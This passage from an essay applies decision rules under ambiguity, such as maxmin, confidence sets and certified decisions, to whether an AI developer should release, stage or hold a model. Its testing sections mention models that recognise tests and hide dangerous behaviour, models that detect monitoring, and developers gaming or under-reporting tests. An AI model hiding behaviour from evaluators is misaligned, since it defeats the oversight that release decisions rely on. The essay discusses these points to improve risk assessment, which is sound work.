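A value near 0.5 means that the statistician can do no better than a coin toss, and a value near zero means that the statistician could easily identify the wrong model from the data. The analyst lowers θ, which makes the worst case more extreme, until the error falls to a chosen threshold. *Sovereign Default Risk and Uncertainty Premia* (2015), for example, uses a record of 74 observations and a threshold of 0.2. Both the threshold and the equal weights on the two errors are conventions. Equal weights seem a poor fit for AI releases, where missing a dangerous AI model does far more harm than a false alarm.

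The set shrinks as data accumulate. In the simplest case, the worst-case model shifts the average of a noisy process by a constant amount g, measured relative to the noise. The upper limit that Anderson and colleagues derive for the error then becomes

½ × e^(−g²N/8)

where N is the length of the record. This limit halves at regular intervals, but the intervals can be long. *Dynamic Models with Robust Decision Makers* (2018) contains an application to consumption growth in which halving the error takes roughly another 32 years of data. For this reason, Anderson and colleagues have their decision-maker treat misspecification as permanent and make no attempt to learn the correct model.

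Applied to the release decision, the method treats each past release of a comparable AI model as one observation. Suppose the statistician guesses that p is 0.0005 unless a catastrophe has happened. After 20 releases, this guess is wrong 67 per cent of the time if p is really 0.02, and 1 per cent of the time if p is 0.0005, so the average error is 34 per cent. Bringing the average below 20 per cent takes about 50 releases. With only three comparable releases, even p = 0.26 would stay in the set. The method therefore fails when data are scarce, because it keeps every probability model that the data can't reject, including those nobody finds plausible. New AI models also differ from old ones, so it is unclear how many past releases should count.

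Hansen and Sargent choose the size of the set of models using the worst case for a particular decision, and that worst case may differ between full and staged release. *Minimizing Sensitivity to Model Misspecification* (2018) instead uses one size for the whole set, chosen so that no model inside it is easier to detect than the threshold allows. A regulator comparing several options would probably prefer this approach because it applies the same set to all of them.

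### Confidence sets from clean trials

Test results can limit p more directly. Suppose a developer runs n independent trials, each with a probability p of failing, and none of them fails. The chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)^n. A 95 per cent confidence set keeps every p for which this chance is at least 5 per cent, so the top of the set solves

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

The solution is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 20 is almost exactly 3. About 250 clean trials therefore rule out a p of 0.012 or more, which is enough for a developer using maxmin to choose staged release. About 3,370 clean trials rule out a p of 0.00089 or more, which is enough for full release.

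The number of trials and the confidence level determine the size of this set, and neither depends on anyone's opinion of the AI model. At 99 per cent confidence, the two requirements rise to about 380 and 5,180 trials. A single failure also raises them, so that ruling out 0.012 at 95 per cent confidence takes about 395 trials instead of 250.

In the example, p is the probability that a whole release causes a catastrophe, so a representative trial would be the release of a comparable model, monitored for as long as it remains in use. Nobody can run 250 such trials. Developers instead test single requests or tasks, and a release may involve a million occasions on which a catastrophe could begin. To keep p below 0.012, the probability on each occasion must be below about 1.2 in 100 million, and establishing that would take about 250 million clean trials. Testers also can't let a real catastrophe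 happen, so they have to look for warning signs, such as a model completing a simulated attack.

The tests may also not be independent. If 250 tests consist of five groups of 50 nearly identical prompts, they may provide only about as much information as five independent trials, which would raise the upper limit from 1.2 per cent to 45 per cent. Selective reporting can also undermine the result. Even if p is 0.012, a developer who runs 20 batches of 250 trials has a 63 per cent chance of getting at least one batch with no failures to publish. Jackson and colleagues list under-reporting and the gaming of tests among the workshop's concerns.

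### Hidden failures and changed conditions

Model evaluations may also miss failures that would occur in real use. If tests reveal only a share s of them, the upper limit on p rises from about 3/n to about 3/(sn). When s is 10 per cent, the developer needs 2,500 clean trials instead of 250 to rule out values of p above about 0.012, and when s is zero, no number of trials is enough.

One reason s may be low is weak elicitation, where testers fail to draw out everything the model can do. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) notes that adversarial testing is limited by the testers' imagination, since they choose the prompts, the setting and the hazards to look for. It discusses a study by the research organization RAND in which teams played attackers planning a biological attack. Access to a language model made little difference to their plans, but Carpenter and colleagues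 ask whether the same teams would later have found a deadlier weapon or another way to use the model. Real attackers have more time and can share what works.

Some models already recognise tests and behave differently in them. For such a model, s may be close to zero for the failures that matter most. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that a new model hides dangerous behaviour whenever someone tests it, and that such a model would cause a catastrophe half the time after a full release. This possibility alone makes p at least 0.005, and a clean test record cannot lower that minimum, because a model that hides its behaviour passes every test.

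Conditions also change after release. Users connect the AI model to new tools, attackers change tactics and defenders respond. Jackson and colleagues observe that most current risk models describe a likely attack against an assumed defence at a single moment. Even a valid confidence set would cover only the conditions the developer tested.

Benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks, also can't separate a capable model from a much more capable one once the best models score near the maximum. Jackson and colleagues therefore treat benchmark scores mainly as evidence that a capability exists, not as a measure of how likely or harmful its use would be. They welcome more open-ended tests, such as the simulated computer networks that the UK's AI Security Institute uses to test hacking ability.

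Testing is still useful, but bad results are more informative than clean ones. A model that carries out an attack in a test can probably do so in use, whereas a model that doesn't may only have lacked the right prompt. A developer can reasonably let bad results raise the highest risk estimate in its set quickly and clean results lower it only slowly.

### From a confidence set to a guarantee

If the conditions for a confidence set do hold, a decision-maker with no statistical training can still make use of one. Andrews and Chen (2025), in *Certified Decisions*, describe an analyst who studies some data Y and hands over a recommended action together with a certificate R(Y), an upper limit on the loss from that action. The certificate is valid if

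Pr( loss from the recommended action ≤ R(Y) ) ≥ 1 − α

for every process that might have generated the data. With α at 5 per cent, for example, the loss exceeds the limit at most one time in 20.

The analyst builds a confidence set, finds each action's worst loss over that set, recommends the action whose worst loss is smallest, and reports that loss as the certificate. This is essentially maxmin applied to a confidence set. Andrews and Chen prove that analysts can limit themselves to this procedure, because for any valid certificate made another way, some confidence set gives one at least as tight, apart from an arbitrarily small margin. The theorem does not identify the best confidence set.

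The decision-maker then has to choose between the recommendation and a safe default with a known cost C, on a scale where every loss lies between 0 and 1. If she accepts the recommendation only when R(Y) is no greater than C, her expected loss is at most

C + α(1 − C)

When the certificate is correct, she loses no more by accepting than by choosing the default. The certificate is wrong with probability at most α, and then she loses at most 1, which is 1 − C more than under the default.

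In the release decision, holding is the safe default. Suppose the analyst recommends staged release if there are 250 clean trials, and the developer otherwise holds. Staged release would be worth −4,940 units if p were 1, so with α at 5 per cent, the average result under the general guarantee could be as much as 247 units worse than holding. That is about four times the benefit of staged release, so the guarantee looks nearly worthless.

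However, a model with a very high p would almost certainly fail at least one of the 250 trials, so the developer's worst average result is only about 0.35 units below holding, at p around 0.016. The general guarantee is much weaker because it assumes only that the certificate is valid. The 0.35 figure also assumes that the trials are independent and representative, and the trials in model evaluations are not.

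A decision-maker who cares only about the worst case, and knows only that the certificate is valid, should always take the default, because any other choice could lead to a slightly higher loss. Andrews and Chen therefore study someone who weighs both the worst case and her own beliefs. She thinks that lower certificates generally go with lower losses, and that an action whose certificate equals C is better than the default.

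If accepting any recommendations is worthwhile for her, she should accept whenever R(Y) is at most C. She should refuse once the certificate is so high that her own beliefs favour the default. In between, she should accept with a probability that falls as the certificate rises. The more weight she gives to the worst case, the less often she should accept in this middle region, and with enough weight she should stop accepting at all. A regulator could hardly decide a release by lottery, so the simple threshold is probably more useful for AI.

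Andrews and Chen also suggest that an analyst could back a certificate with money by selling insurance that pays one unit if the loss exceeds the certificate, for a premium of α. This would discourage careless certificates for ordinary losses, but it would not work for a catastrophe that bankrupts the insurer.

### Causal scenarios with a range on each step

When direct data are lacking, analysts can break a catastrophe into steps and estimate each one. There is no settled way to do this for frontier AI. Ziosi and colleagues note that most AI-specific risk standards predate general-purpose models and deal with narrow systems. The European Union's code of practice calls for developers to use "state of the art" risk modelling but doesn't define it. Jackson and colleagues compare two proposals.

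In the scenario-based approach, analysts first choose representative combinations of attacker, target and method. For each combination, they estimate how often attacks begin, how likely each step is to succeed and how much harm results. They use historical data to estimate these numbers without AI, then ask experts how a model with given benchmark scores would change each one. They draw thousands of random values from the experts' ranges to produce a distribution of annual damage. Researchers have applied this method to AI-assisted cyberattacks, and it can show which step most limits an attacker.

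The other approach uses a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects and each variable's probability depends on its causes. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) uses one to estimate the probability that a cyber threat crosses a limit that would trigger a response, such as a pause in deployment. The network can include defences as well as attacks. However, a standard network can't represent feedback, such as attackers and defenders adapting to each other. It also needs many estimates. For example, a yes-or-no variable with ten yes-or-no causes needs 1,024 probabilities.

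Scenarios are useful for deciding which safeguard to improve, and networks for judging whether a risk has crossed a threshold. Analysts can build an ambiguity set from either by keeping a range of probabilities for each step instead of a single number. The size of the set then depends on the width of the ranges and the number of steps. If a catastrophe requires six steps, each with a probability between 20 and 50 per cent given the steps before it, the probability of all six is between 0.000064 and 0.0156. Different values in that range favour full release, staged release and holding, although none of the ranges for individual steps looks unreasonable.

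Analysts can also go wrong by treating the steps as independent. A model that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at evading detection. Suppose a model is equally likely to be weak, with a 20 per cent chance of completing each step, or strong, with a 50 per cent chance. The probability that it completes all six steps is about 0.78 per cent. An analyst who assumes independence and uses the average of 35 per cent for each step gets 0.18 per cent, less than a quarter of the right answer. Modelling the connections takes more data, because five quantities form ten pairs and ten quantities form 45.

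We can't use historical outcomes to tell which risk model is right, because the catastrophes being modelled haven't happened. Jackson and colleagues propose checking parts of a model instead, for instance by running trials that measure how much AI helps novice hackers and comparing the results with the experts' estimates. They also favour keeping several models with different structures and perhaps averaging them, as weather forecasters do. Forecasters can weight their models by past accuracy, but that isn't possible for AI catastrophes, so there is a good case for keeping the models separate and using them as the ambiguity set. The models needn't agree closely, since in the release decision, estimates of p that differ by a factor of 13 can all lead to staged release.

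### Harms nobody has listed

Causal scenarios cover only the dangers people have thought of. Several workshop participants concluded that current methods may give lower limits on risk, although a regulator setting a safety threshold needs an upper limit. A relative-entropy ball also leaves out dangers nobody has thought of, because it covers only outcomes in the reference model.

Carpenter and colleagues propose a process for filling in some of the missing outcomes. They sort harms into those people have observed, those people have imagined but not observed, and those nobody has imagined. Relying only on observed harms leads people to assume that nothing can be worse than the worst event on record, which the writer Nassim Taleb calls the Lucretius problem.

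In each round, one group writes a detailed story of a new catastrophe. A separate group of insurance underwriters estimates how often it would happen and how much damage it would do. An agency adds these estimates to its running total, publishes them and asks for another story. US terrorism insurance already has something similar. In one exercise, insurers had to estimate their losses from an imaginary car bomb spreading radioactive caesium across part of Atlanta, given the street corner, the amount of explosive and the wind.

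If the underwriters expect a catastrophe λ times a year with an average loss of ξ, it adds λ × ξ to the expected annual loss. Carpenter and colleagues compare this with an analyst who does no organized speculation and notices each imagined harm only with probability π. On average, that analyst underestimates the annual loss by (1 − π) × λ × ξ. For instance, a catastrophe that costs 50,000 units and is expected once in 1,000 years adds 50 units a year, and an analyst with a 20 per cent chance of noticing it misses 40 of those units on average.

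This result follows partly from how Carpenter and colleagues set up the comparison. They measure the analyst's error against the underwriters' estimate, so the formula can't show that the underwriters are right. In an extension, they allow the underwriters to make errors about losses, but assume that these errors average to zero. They haven't tested the process on AI, and say the best way to find out whether it is worthwhile is to try it.

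A process that rewards frightening stories might also exaggerate the danger. Carpenter and colleagues want to keep storytellers and underwriters apart so that the underwriters can give a vivid but implausible story a very low frequency. This works only if the underwriters are sceptical. If they are as anxious as the storytellers, the process can lead a regulator to ban or delay AI that an analyst who had never heard the story would have allowed.

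Teams will fail to imagine some harms no matter how long they speculate. They may keep inventing variations on familiar disasters, and malicious people might learn from what they publish. A misaligned AI system could even choose harms that nobody had prepared for, so Carpenter and colleagues suggest keeping some scenarios private. Speculation is a sensible way to lengthen the list of outcomes considered in a release decision, but a developer should not treat the longer list as complete.

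### Tests of a reasonable set

No method automatically produces the right set of probability models, but some sets are easier to defend than others. People outside the process should be able to see why each model is included, the set should shrink when informative evidence comes in, and no single person with fringe views should be able to widen it at will.

| Method | Can outsiders see why a model is included? | Does the set shrink with evidence? | Can one person widen it? |
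|---|---|---|---|
| Full range of expert forecasts | Only if the experts give reasons | Only if the experts change their minds | Yes, with one extreme forecast |
| Relative-entropy ball | Not without translating η into probabilities | Only if someone lowers η | Yes, if one person chooses η |
| Detection-error probabilities | Partly | Yes, but often slowly | Yes, if one person chooses the threshold |
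| Confidence set from tests | Yes | Yes, if the tests are representative | Not without a real failure |
| Causal scenarios | Yes, step by step | Yes, where someone can test a step | Yes, by adding a scenario or stretching a range |

Causal scenarios are probably the best starting point for AI, mainly because they are the easiest to explain. *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that an explicit network makes disagreements clear. Two experts who put p at 0.0005 and 0.02 may find that they agree on five steps and differ only about whether human oversight would catch a dangerous action. They can then debate that step and perhaps test it.

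Before collecting evidence, a developer could also ask the supporters of each extreme model what result would lead them to drop it. If they can't name one, the model reflects their temperament more than evidence. A reasonable set of models should also be able to grow. Jackson and colleagues recommend recording the assumptions behind every estimate and revising the estimates when something important changes, such as the release of a much more capable AI model or the discovery of a new kind of attack. For example, if tests show that AI models can detect monitoring, any estimate based on the assumption that they can't needs a wider range. The same checks apply to sets of possible values for other unknowns, such as how little safety research might achieve.

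Cranks are most dangerous under maxmin, where the highest estimate alone can decide the outcome. Suppose 19 members of a panel put p below 0.01 and one puts it at 0.3. Taking the highest estimate leads to holding, but requiring at least three supporters for any probability model leads to staged or full release. Whoever approves the set should fix such a requirement before seeing the estimates and apply it to the low end too, because the low end matters for minimax regret.

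A lone dissenter may be right, particularly about a danger that others haven't considered. One person should therefore be able to widen the set of probability models by producing evidence that others can check, such as a repeatable way around the AI model's safeguards.

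## Do worst-case rules make decisions too cautious?

With p between 0.0001 and 0.02, maxmin expected utility led the developer to hold back an AI model that it would have released in stages using an equal-weight average of the estimates. Critics of worst-case reasoning expect such results, and they usually combine four complaints: worst-case rules ignore how likely the worst case is, ignore large benefits, forbid every option when doing nothing is also dangerous, and let anyone force a halt by imagining something worse. These complaints rest on different premises, and one may be valid against a rule when the others are not.

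### Ignoring how likely the worst case is

The economist John Harsanyi made the first complaint against the philosopher John Rawls, who had used maximin in his theory of justice. Harsanyi (1975), in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?*, imagines a New Yorker with two job offers, one of which requires a flight to Chicago:

| Choice | The plane crashes | The plane lands safely |
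|---|---|---|
| New York job | Poor job, alive | Poor job, alive |
| Chicago job | Dead | Excellent job, alive |

In Harsanyi's example, the worst result of choosing a job in New York is a poor job, and the worst result of choosing one in Chicago is death in a plane crash. Maximin therefore requires taking the New York job, no matter how safe flying is or how good the Chicago job is. Someone who took the principle seriously could never cross a street, drive over a bridge or get married. Harsanyi attributes this problem to a failure of continuity, because the decision can depend entirely on an outcome the chooser thinks is extremely unlikely.

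This objection is decisive against maximin, which compares worst outcomes. It is much weaker against Gilboa and Schmeidler's version, which compares lowest expected values and assumes continuity. Suppose the Chicago job is worth 100 units more than the New York job, and dying means losing a million units. If credible estimates of the chance of a crash go no higher than one in a million, the expected loss from flying is at most one unit, so Chicago is the better choice under their rule. New York would be better only if the highest credible estimate were above about one in 10,000.

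Maxmin has a similar problem with models, because it ignores the weights on them. The developer holds whether it gives the pessimists an even chance of being right or one chance in a million. Holding would be foolish in the second case, but a developer that confident in its weights faces little ambiguity and should use them. Harsanyi's complaint concerns contingencies to which people are "willing to assign" a low probability, while maxmin is meant for people who have no such probability to assign. The smooth ambiguity model and robust control avoid the problem by giving less influence to models with little support.

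Harsanyi also claims that maximin is reasonable only when the option it selects has about as much expected utility as the best available. When the two principles differ substantially, he thinks expected utility is always right. This is a fair test, but applying it requires a probability. With equal weights on the two estimates of p, holding gives up 9.75 units compared with staged release. With weights of 99 to 1 in the optimists' favour, it gives up about 85 units compared with full release. So how large a mistake maxmin is, if it is one, depends on the disputed weights. Harsanyi's examples are persuasive partly because long records of plane crashes and road accidents let us estimate the probabilities.

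Economists have also objected that maximin suits only people who are infinitely averse to risk. But maxmin expected utility separates aversion to risk from caution about models. The developer in the release example is not averse to risk, since it values a sure 60 units the same as an even chance of 120 and otherwise nothing. It holds back the release only because of the models in its set.

### Ignoring large benefits

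Rawls recommended maximin only when the chooser has no reliable probabilities, cares little about gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees, and would find the worst results of the other options unacceptable. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner later used these conditions to defend a precautionary principle for environmental policy. When all three hold, the case for caution is strong but rather trivial, since the chooser gives up something of little value to avoid a possible disaster. For AI, the doubtful condition is that the chooser cares little about further gains.

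Cass Sunstein takes a similar view of regulation in *Maximin* (2019). He calls the rule "a terrible idea" in general, because it will probably reduce well-being, but finds it attractive in four situations. In the first, the worst case is bad and fairly probable, and in the second, it is improbable but extremely bad. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis may already favour eliminating the worst case in both. The third situation involves fat tails, where very bad outcomes are more probable than merely bad ones. The fourth is Knightian uncertainty, where regulators can't assign probabilities at all.

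The fourth situation is the only one in which maximin clearly offers something that cost-benefit analysis can't. Even there, Sunstein sees a difficulty if eliminating the danger would be very expensive or would rule out very large gains. His support for maximin therefore depends on how much would have to be spent or given up. A regulator can often estimate this trade-off without probabilities, by asking how much worse the worst case is under one option than under another, and how much the cautious option gives up.

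Maxmin expected utility counts only the benefits that remain in the worst model. If staged release were worth 101 units instead of 60, maxmin would choose it even with p as high as 0.02. But the rule neglects benefits that are themselves uncertain. Suppose staged release might also lead to a medical breakthrough worth 5,000 units, with a probability between zero and 10 per cent. At the midpoint, this possibility is worth 250 units, about four times the ordinary benefit of staging. Maxmin gives it no value because its probability is zero in the worst model. If evidence showed the probability was at least 1 per cent, the possibility would be worth at least 50 units, and maxmin would choose staged release.

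Someone could try to avoid this result by describing the missed breakthrough as a loss of up to 500 units from holding. Maxmin would then choose staged release, although only the description would have changed. Expected utility and minimax regret give the same answer under either description because they depend only on the differences between options within each model. Anyone using maxmin therefore has to fix the description in advance, preferably by valuing final outcomes. Patients who miss a cure are as ill as they would have been if the cure were impossible, so a possible cure should count as an uncertain benefit of release, not as a loss from holding.

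Sunstein points out that such "miracles" may be a mirror image of worst cases. *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle* (Kaivanto, 2025) uses the same symmetry in a model of AI regulation. The regulator compares the expected loss from wrongly blocking a technology with the expected loss from wrongly allowing it. It should block the technology if the ratio of the first loss to the second is low, allow it if the ratio is high, and wait and monitor in between. If the available science gives no way to tell dangerous technologies from safe ones, the middle range disappears and the regulator avoids the error with the larger expected loss.

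Kaivanto argues that moderate forms of the precautionary principle and its rival, the "innovation principle", are compatible because both take into account the risk of allowing harmful technologies and the risk of blocking beneficial ones. The extreme forms rule out any trade-off against one value, which violates the continuity condition that Harsanyi accused maximin of violating. Kaivanto's example of the extreme innovation principle is a 2019 report by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, which argues that speculative harms should not hold back concrete benefits. That argument is as one-sided as a precautionary rule that ignores benefits.

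### What a delay might cost

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom makes the most detailed argument that delay itself is deadly. He says that developing superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) is more like risky surgery for a fatal illness than like Russian roulette. About 170,000 people die every day, and superintelligence might cure the diseases and reverse the ageing that kill most of them.

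His simplest model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. Without it, the average person has 40 years left. With it, everyone has the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If a launch kills everyone with probability x, it raises life expectancy as long as

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any x below about 97 per cent. If superintelligence extended life expectancy to only 60 years, the limit would be 33 per cent.

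Bostrom then lets the planner wait while safety research lowers the risk. The table shows the delay that maximizes life expectancy, with no discounting of later years:

| Yearly fall in risk | Initial risk 20% | Initial risk 50% | Initial risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years |
| 10% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
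| 50% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |

It follows from Bostrom's equations that a planner who waits should launch once the risk has fallen to

(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

where m₀ is the yearly death rate before the launch, m₁ is the rate after a successful launch, and r is the rate at which research lowers the risk. When the risk falls by 10 per cent a year, this is about 19 per cent. More waiting would make the launch safer, but too many people would die in the meantime.

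The results depend on how much people value distant years. If people discount future years at 3 per cent annually, research makes no progress and the initial risk is 50 per cent, the planner should never launch. In Bostrom's more elaborate models, safety research goes fastest once the finished system exists, so the best plan is often to develop the system quickly and pause for some months or a few years before deploying it widely.

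Bostrom counts only the interests of people alive today, and warns that the analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy. Someone who also gave weight to future generations would consider extinction much worse, because it would prevent those generations from existing. The models also assume that the benefits of success are known. A maxmin planner who thought that superintelligence might extend life expectancy to between 60 and 1,400 years would accept a risk of 33 per cent, not 97. If the planner thought it might add no years, they would accept no risk.

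The constant death rate also overstates how many people would die during a short delay. A life expectancy of 40 years at a constant rate means that 2.5 per cent of people die each year, but the actual 170,000 deaths a day are about 0.75 per cent of the world's population a year. If the formula uses that lower rate and the risk falls by 10 per cent a year, the planner should launch at a risk of about 6 per cent instead of 19 per cent. If the risk starts at 20 per cent, the planner should therefore wait several years instead of eight months.

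Delay also has economic costs. If AI raises growth from 2 to 10 per cent a year, as Jones assumes, a one-year delay would leave people about 8 per cent poorer in every later year than they would otherwise have been. But these figures are for a delay to the whole technology. If one developer holds back one model for a month while others continue, that will probably delay superintelligence by much less than a month. Bostrom's argument therefore matters more for a general pause in scaling than for an individual release, where the benefits are closer to the 60 or 100 units in the example.

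Bronwyn Howell of the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a free-market think tank, objects to precaution for a different reason. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence in a World of Uncertainty* (Howell, 2024) argues that risk management suits older software, which engineers built for precision, but not generative AI, which adapts continuously and interacts with complex social systems. Because nobody can know all the outcomes in advance, she says, rules based on foreseen harms can't prevent the others. She considers some harm inevitable while society learns, and prefers rules for specific uses, along with insurance and other ways to remedy harm afterwards.

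An AEI article compares early regulation of generative AI to "red flag laws", the nineteenth-century rules that required a person with a warning flag to walk ahead of a motor vehicle. It warns that such laws sacrifice new benefits, may target the wrong harms and change how people behave.

Howell's proposal is sensible for harms that people can recover from but weak for catastrophes, because compensation requires surviving victims and someone who can pay them. Prevention also needn't depend on foreseeing each harm. Limited access reduces the damage from a capability that nobody has thought of, and lets the developer withdraw the model once somebody discovers that capability. The argument also doesn't favour a single best estimate over a robust rule, since a regulator who doesn't know the possible outcomes can't calculate their expected value either.

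### When waiting is dangerous too

Sunstein's *The Paralyzing Principle* criticizes a precautionary principle that forbids any step that creates a risk. Because every option carries some risk, including inaction, the principle forbids them all. For example, a regulator that bans a medicine to prevent side effects leaves patients exposed to the disease.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* gives two replies. Most versions of the principle apply only to severe threats, and the dangers of acting and not acting are rarely equal. The philosopher Daniel Steel adds a consistency test, under which the same principle must not forbid the precaution itself. Among the precautions that pass, Steel would choose the cheapest.

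A rule can paralyse a decision-maker if it vetoes options instead of ranking them. The philosopher Martin Peterson formulated a veto rule that removes every option with any chance of an outcome below some limit. If holding an AI model also carries some chance of catastrophe, this rule removes all three options in the release decision. Maxmin ranks options by their lowest value, so at least one always comes first, even if it ties with others. The ranking can still be badly wrong if the developer includes the dangers of acting but leaves out those of waiting.

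The basic release example treats holding as perfectly safe. Suppose instead that if the developer holds, a less careful rival releases a similar model, which causes the same 50,000-unit loss with a probability of up to 0.002. Suppose also that either kind of release by the developer removes this danger, perhaps by helping defenders fix the weaknesses the rival's model would exploit. The probability p can still be as high as 0.02.

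| Option | Lowest value if holding is safe | Lowest value with the rival included |
|---|---|---|
| Full release | −900 | −900 |
| Staged release | −40 | −40 |
| Holding | 0 | −100 |

Staged release is now the best option under maxmin. In the worst case, staging cuts p from 0.02 to 0.002, the same probability of catastrophe as holding, and it also brings a benefit of 60 units. With the same pessimism about the developer's own model, maxmin can therefore favour either holding or acting, depending on whether the analyst has modelled the dangers of waiting.

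The decision changes even if the upper limit on the rival's danger is below 0.002. Any limit above 0.0008, or one chance in 1,250, puts holding's lowest value below staged release's −40. The decision depends more on how much of the danger the developer can remove. If the rival is equally dangerous whatever the developer does, all three options lose 100 units to it in the worst case. Their lowest values are then −1,000, −140 and −100, so maxmin selects holding again. Staged release wins only if it removes more than 40 per cent of the rival's danger.

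"Someone else will build it anyway" is an argument for release only if releasing makes the rival's model less likely or less harmful. *Radical Optionality*, an essay on AI policy, warns that strict regulation may drive development to places with less oversight. Bostrom likewise warns that a pause could backfire by shifting work to less scrupulous developers, less cooperative states or secret military programmes. These are reasonable concerns, but a release can also add to the danger if it convinces rivals that they must hurry.

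*Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* presents evidence for both sides. Ord, a philosopher, expects that if AI begins to improve itself rapidly, a lab's one-year lead could grow to the equivalent of many years. This makes falling behind a careless rival more dangerous, but it also makes racing more tempting. Ord also thinks the United States and China could eventually agree not to build superintelligence, because increasingly capable systems will make the threat visible. If an agreement brought the rival's danger below 0.0008, holding would again be the maxmin choice, even if the estimates of p stayed the same.

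Leaving out the rival would similarly mislead a developer who uses a single estimate. With p estimated at 0.015, staged release is worth −15 units, so holding looks better as long as it seems safe. But if the estimated danger from the rival is 0.001 and staging removes it, holding is worth −50 units and staged release is best. Paralysis and neglect of the dangers of waiting can therefore occur under either kind of rule. But a developer who uses maxmin has to work harder to account for the dangers of waiting, because finding the worst case for holding takes as much investigation as finding it for release.

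### Stopping a release with a story

If maxmin considers every model that anyone can imagine, one person, such as the lone panel member who put p at 0.3, can stop a release. Averaging has the advantage of limiting that person's influence. If the developer's best estimate of p is 0.0005, giving the 0.3 a weight of one in 1,000 raises the estimate only to about 0.0008, and full release remains the best option.

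Considering every imaginable scenario doesn't reliably lead to caution. Supporters of release can also invent scenarios, such as one in which holding makes it certain that a rival will cause a catastrophe. If people can imagine a scenario for each option in which catastrophe is certain, the lowest values are −49,900 for full release, −49,940 for staged release and −50,000 for holding. Maxmin is meant to guard against disaster, but here it chooses full release, because the loss from catastrophe is the same under every option and only the ordinary benefits differ.

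The remedy is to limit the set by standards that apply equally to stories on both sides. One such standard is the requirement, set out earlier, of several supporters or checkable evidence. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher David Resnik would judge whether a threat is plausible by criteria such as coherence, precedent, explanatory power and simplicity. He accepts that a threat may be plausible even if it is almost impossible. Such a threat has little effect on maxmin expected utility if its model assigns it a suitably tiny probability, but it can determine the decision under a rule that compares worst outcomes.

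It also matters who has to produce the evidence. A developer that can release its AI model until somebody proves it dangerous has a reason not to look for problems, but if it has to prove the model safe beyond all doubt, no evidence will ever be enough. One proposal in the encyclopedia's survey divides the burden of proof. Opponents must first give some evidence that serious harm is possible, so an unsupported story would not be enough. Proponents must then supply information about the activity before they get approval.

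Averages are less resistant to exaggerated stakes, as Posner's valuation of extinction suggested. If the person who puts p at 0.3 also claims that the loss from a catastrophe would be a thousand times as large, giving that view a weight of even one in 1,000 makes holding the best option under a single estimate as well as under maxmin. Both methods therefore need a limit on the losses they consider, and maxmin also needs a limit on the models it includes.

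### The objection that survives

Rules that compare worst outcomes fail in Harsanyi's cases, and vetoes fail because they lead to paralysis. Maxmin is vulnerable to the dangers of waiting and to the invented stories only when its set is one-sided or unbounded. Single estimates share much of this problem, because they also go wrong when analysts omit a rival or place no limit on losses.

Maxmin's neglect of uncertain benefits is harder to fix. Even with a bounded set that includes the dangers of waiting, maxmin gives no value to a possible cure unless someone can show it has at least some minimum chance of success. A developer may accept this when it is giving up 60 units to avoid a possible loss of 50,000. But maxmin is a poor rule for deciding whether to abandon a whole technology, because the largest benefits are probably also the hardest to prove in advance. A rule that also gives some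 weight to the best estimate, such as Ellsberg's, is easier to defend for that decision than maxmin alone.

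## Learning over time: consistency, quotas and speed limits

So far, we have assumed that the developer chooses only once between full release, staged release and holding. In practice, it can start small, learn from the results and choose again. Malladi (2026), in *Robustness in Search and Experimentation*, distinguishes one-off choices, such as a policy that nobody can revise soon, from repeated ones, where the best immediate option may be a mistake because the chooser would learn more from another.

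Worst-case rules such as maxmin have an extra difficulty with repeated choices. Someone who uses one may make a plan for every possible piece of news, then disagree with the plan when the news arrives. Someone who has a single probability distribution can avoid this problem by updating it with Bayes' rule (the standard formula for revising probabilities).

### A plan that the developer later rejects

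Suppose the developer will run a small pilot before deciding on full release. The pilot either comes out clean or reveals a flaw, which the developer repairs for a gain of 50 units. Optimists think a clean result has a 90 per cent chance, and that full release would then be safe and worth 100 units. Pessimists think a clean result has a 10 per cent chance, and that full release would then still carry a 0.6 per cent probability of catastrophe and be worth −200 units. Holding after a clean pilot is worth 0.

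| Plan if the pilot is clean | Value if optimists are right | Value if pessimists are right | Lowest value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release fully | 95 | 25 | 25 |
| Hold | 5 | 45 | 5 |

Before the pilot, a developer using maxmin prefers the plan to release. After a clean pilot, releasing is worth either 100 or −200, and holding is worth 0. Because maxmin ranks options by their worst outcome, the developer now prefers to hold and drops its plan, even though the pilot gave the result it had hoped for.

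The reversal happens because the developer updates each view separately and then again bases the decision on the worst one. The pessimists' view keeps its full influence even though they gave a clean result only a 10 per cent chance. A developer who averaged the two views with equal weights would cut the pessimists' weight from 50 to 10 per cent after a clean pilot. Releasing would then be worth 70 units, and the developer would stick to the plan.

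The same thing happens with Ellsberg's three-colour urn, where a maxmin player prefers bet IV (black or yellow) to bet III (red or yellow). If the player then learns that the ball is not yellow, bet IV wins only on black, which has a chance between zero and two in three, and bet III wins only on red, which has a chance between one in three and certainty. The player switches to bet III.

The chance of red was exactly one in three, but after the news it could also be anything higher, up to one. It is one if the urn has no black balls, and still one in three if the urn has no yellow balls, because "not yellow" then adds no information. Safety tests can be ambiguous in the same way. If a warning sign appears and nobody knows how often harmless AI models produce it, the test may widen the range of credible values for p.

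### Al-Najjar and Weinstein's critique

In *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity*, a 2008 draft of their 2009 article *The Ambiguity Aversion Literature*, Al-Najjar and Weinstein argue that these reversals show the usual choices in Ellsberg's urn are mistakes. They test a choice by asking whether people would be embarrassed by it once someone explained its implications. They argue that each way of dealing with the reversal leads to something embarrassing.

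A naive player, who doesn't foresee the switch, would pay a small fee to choose between bets III and IV later, intending to take bet IV. On hearing "not yellow", the player takes bet III, which was available at the start without the fee, and so ends up worse off whatever colour comes out.

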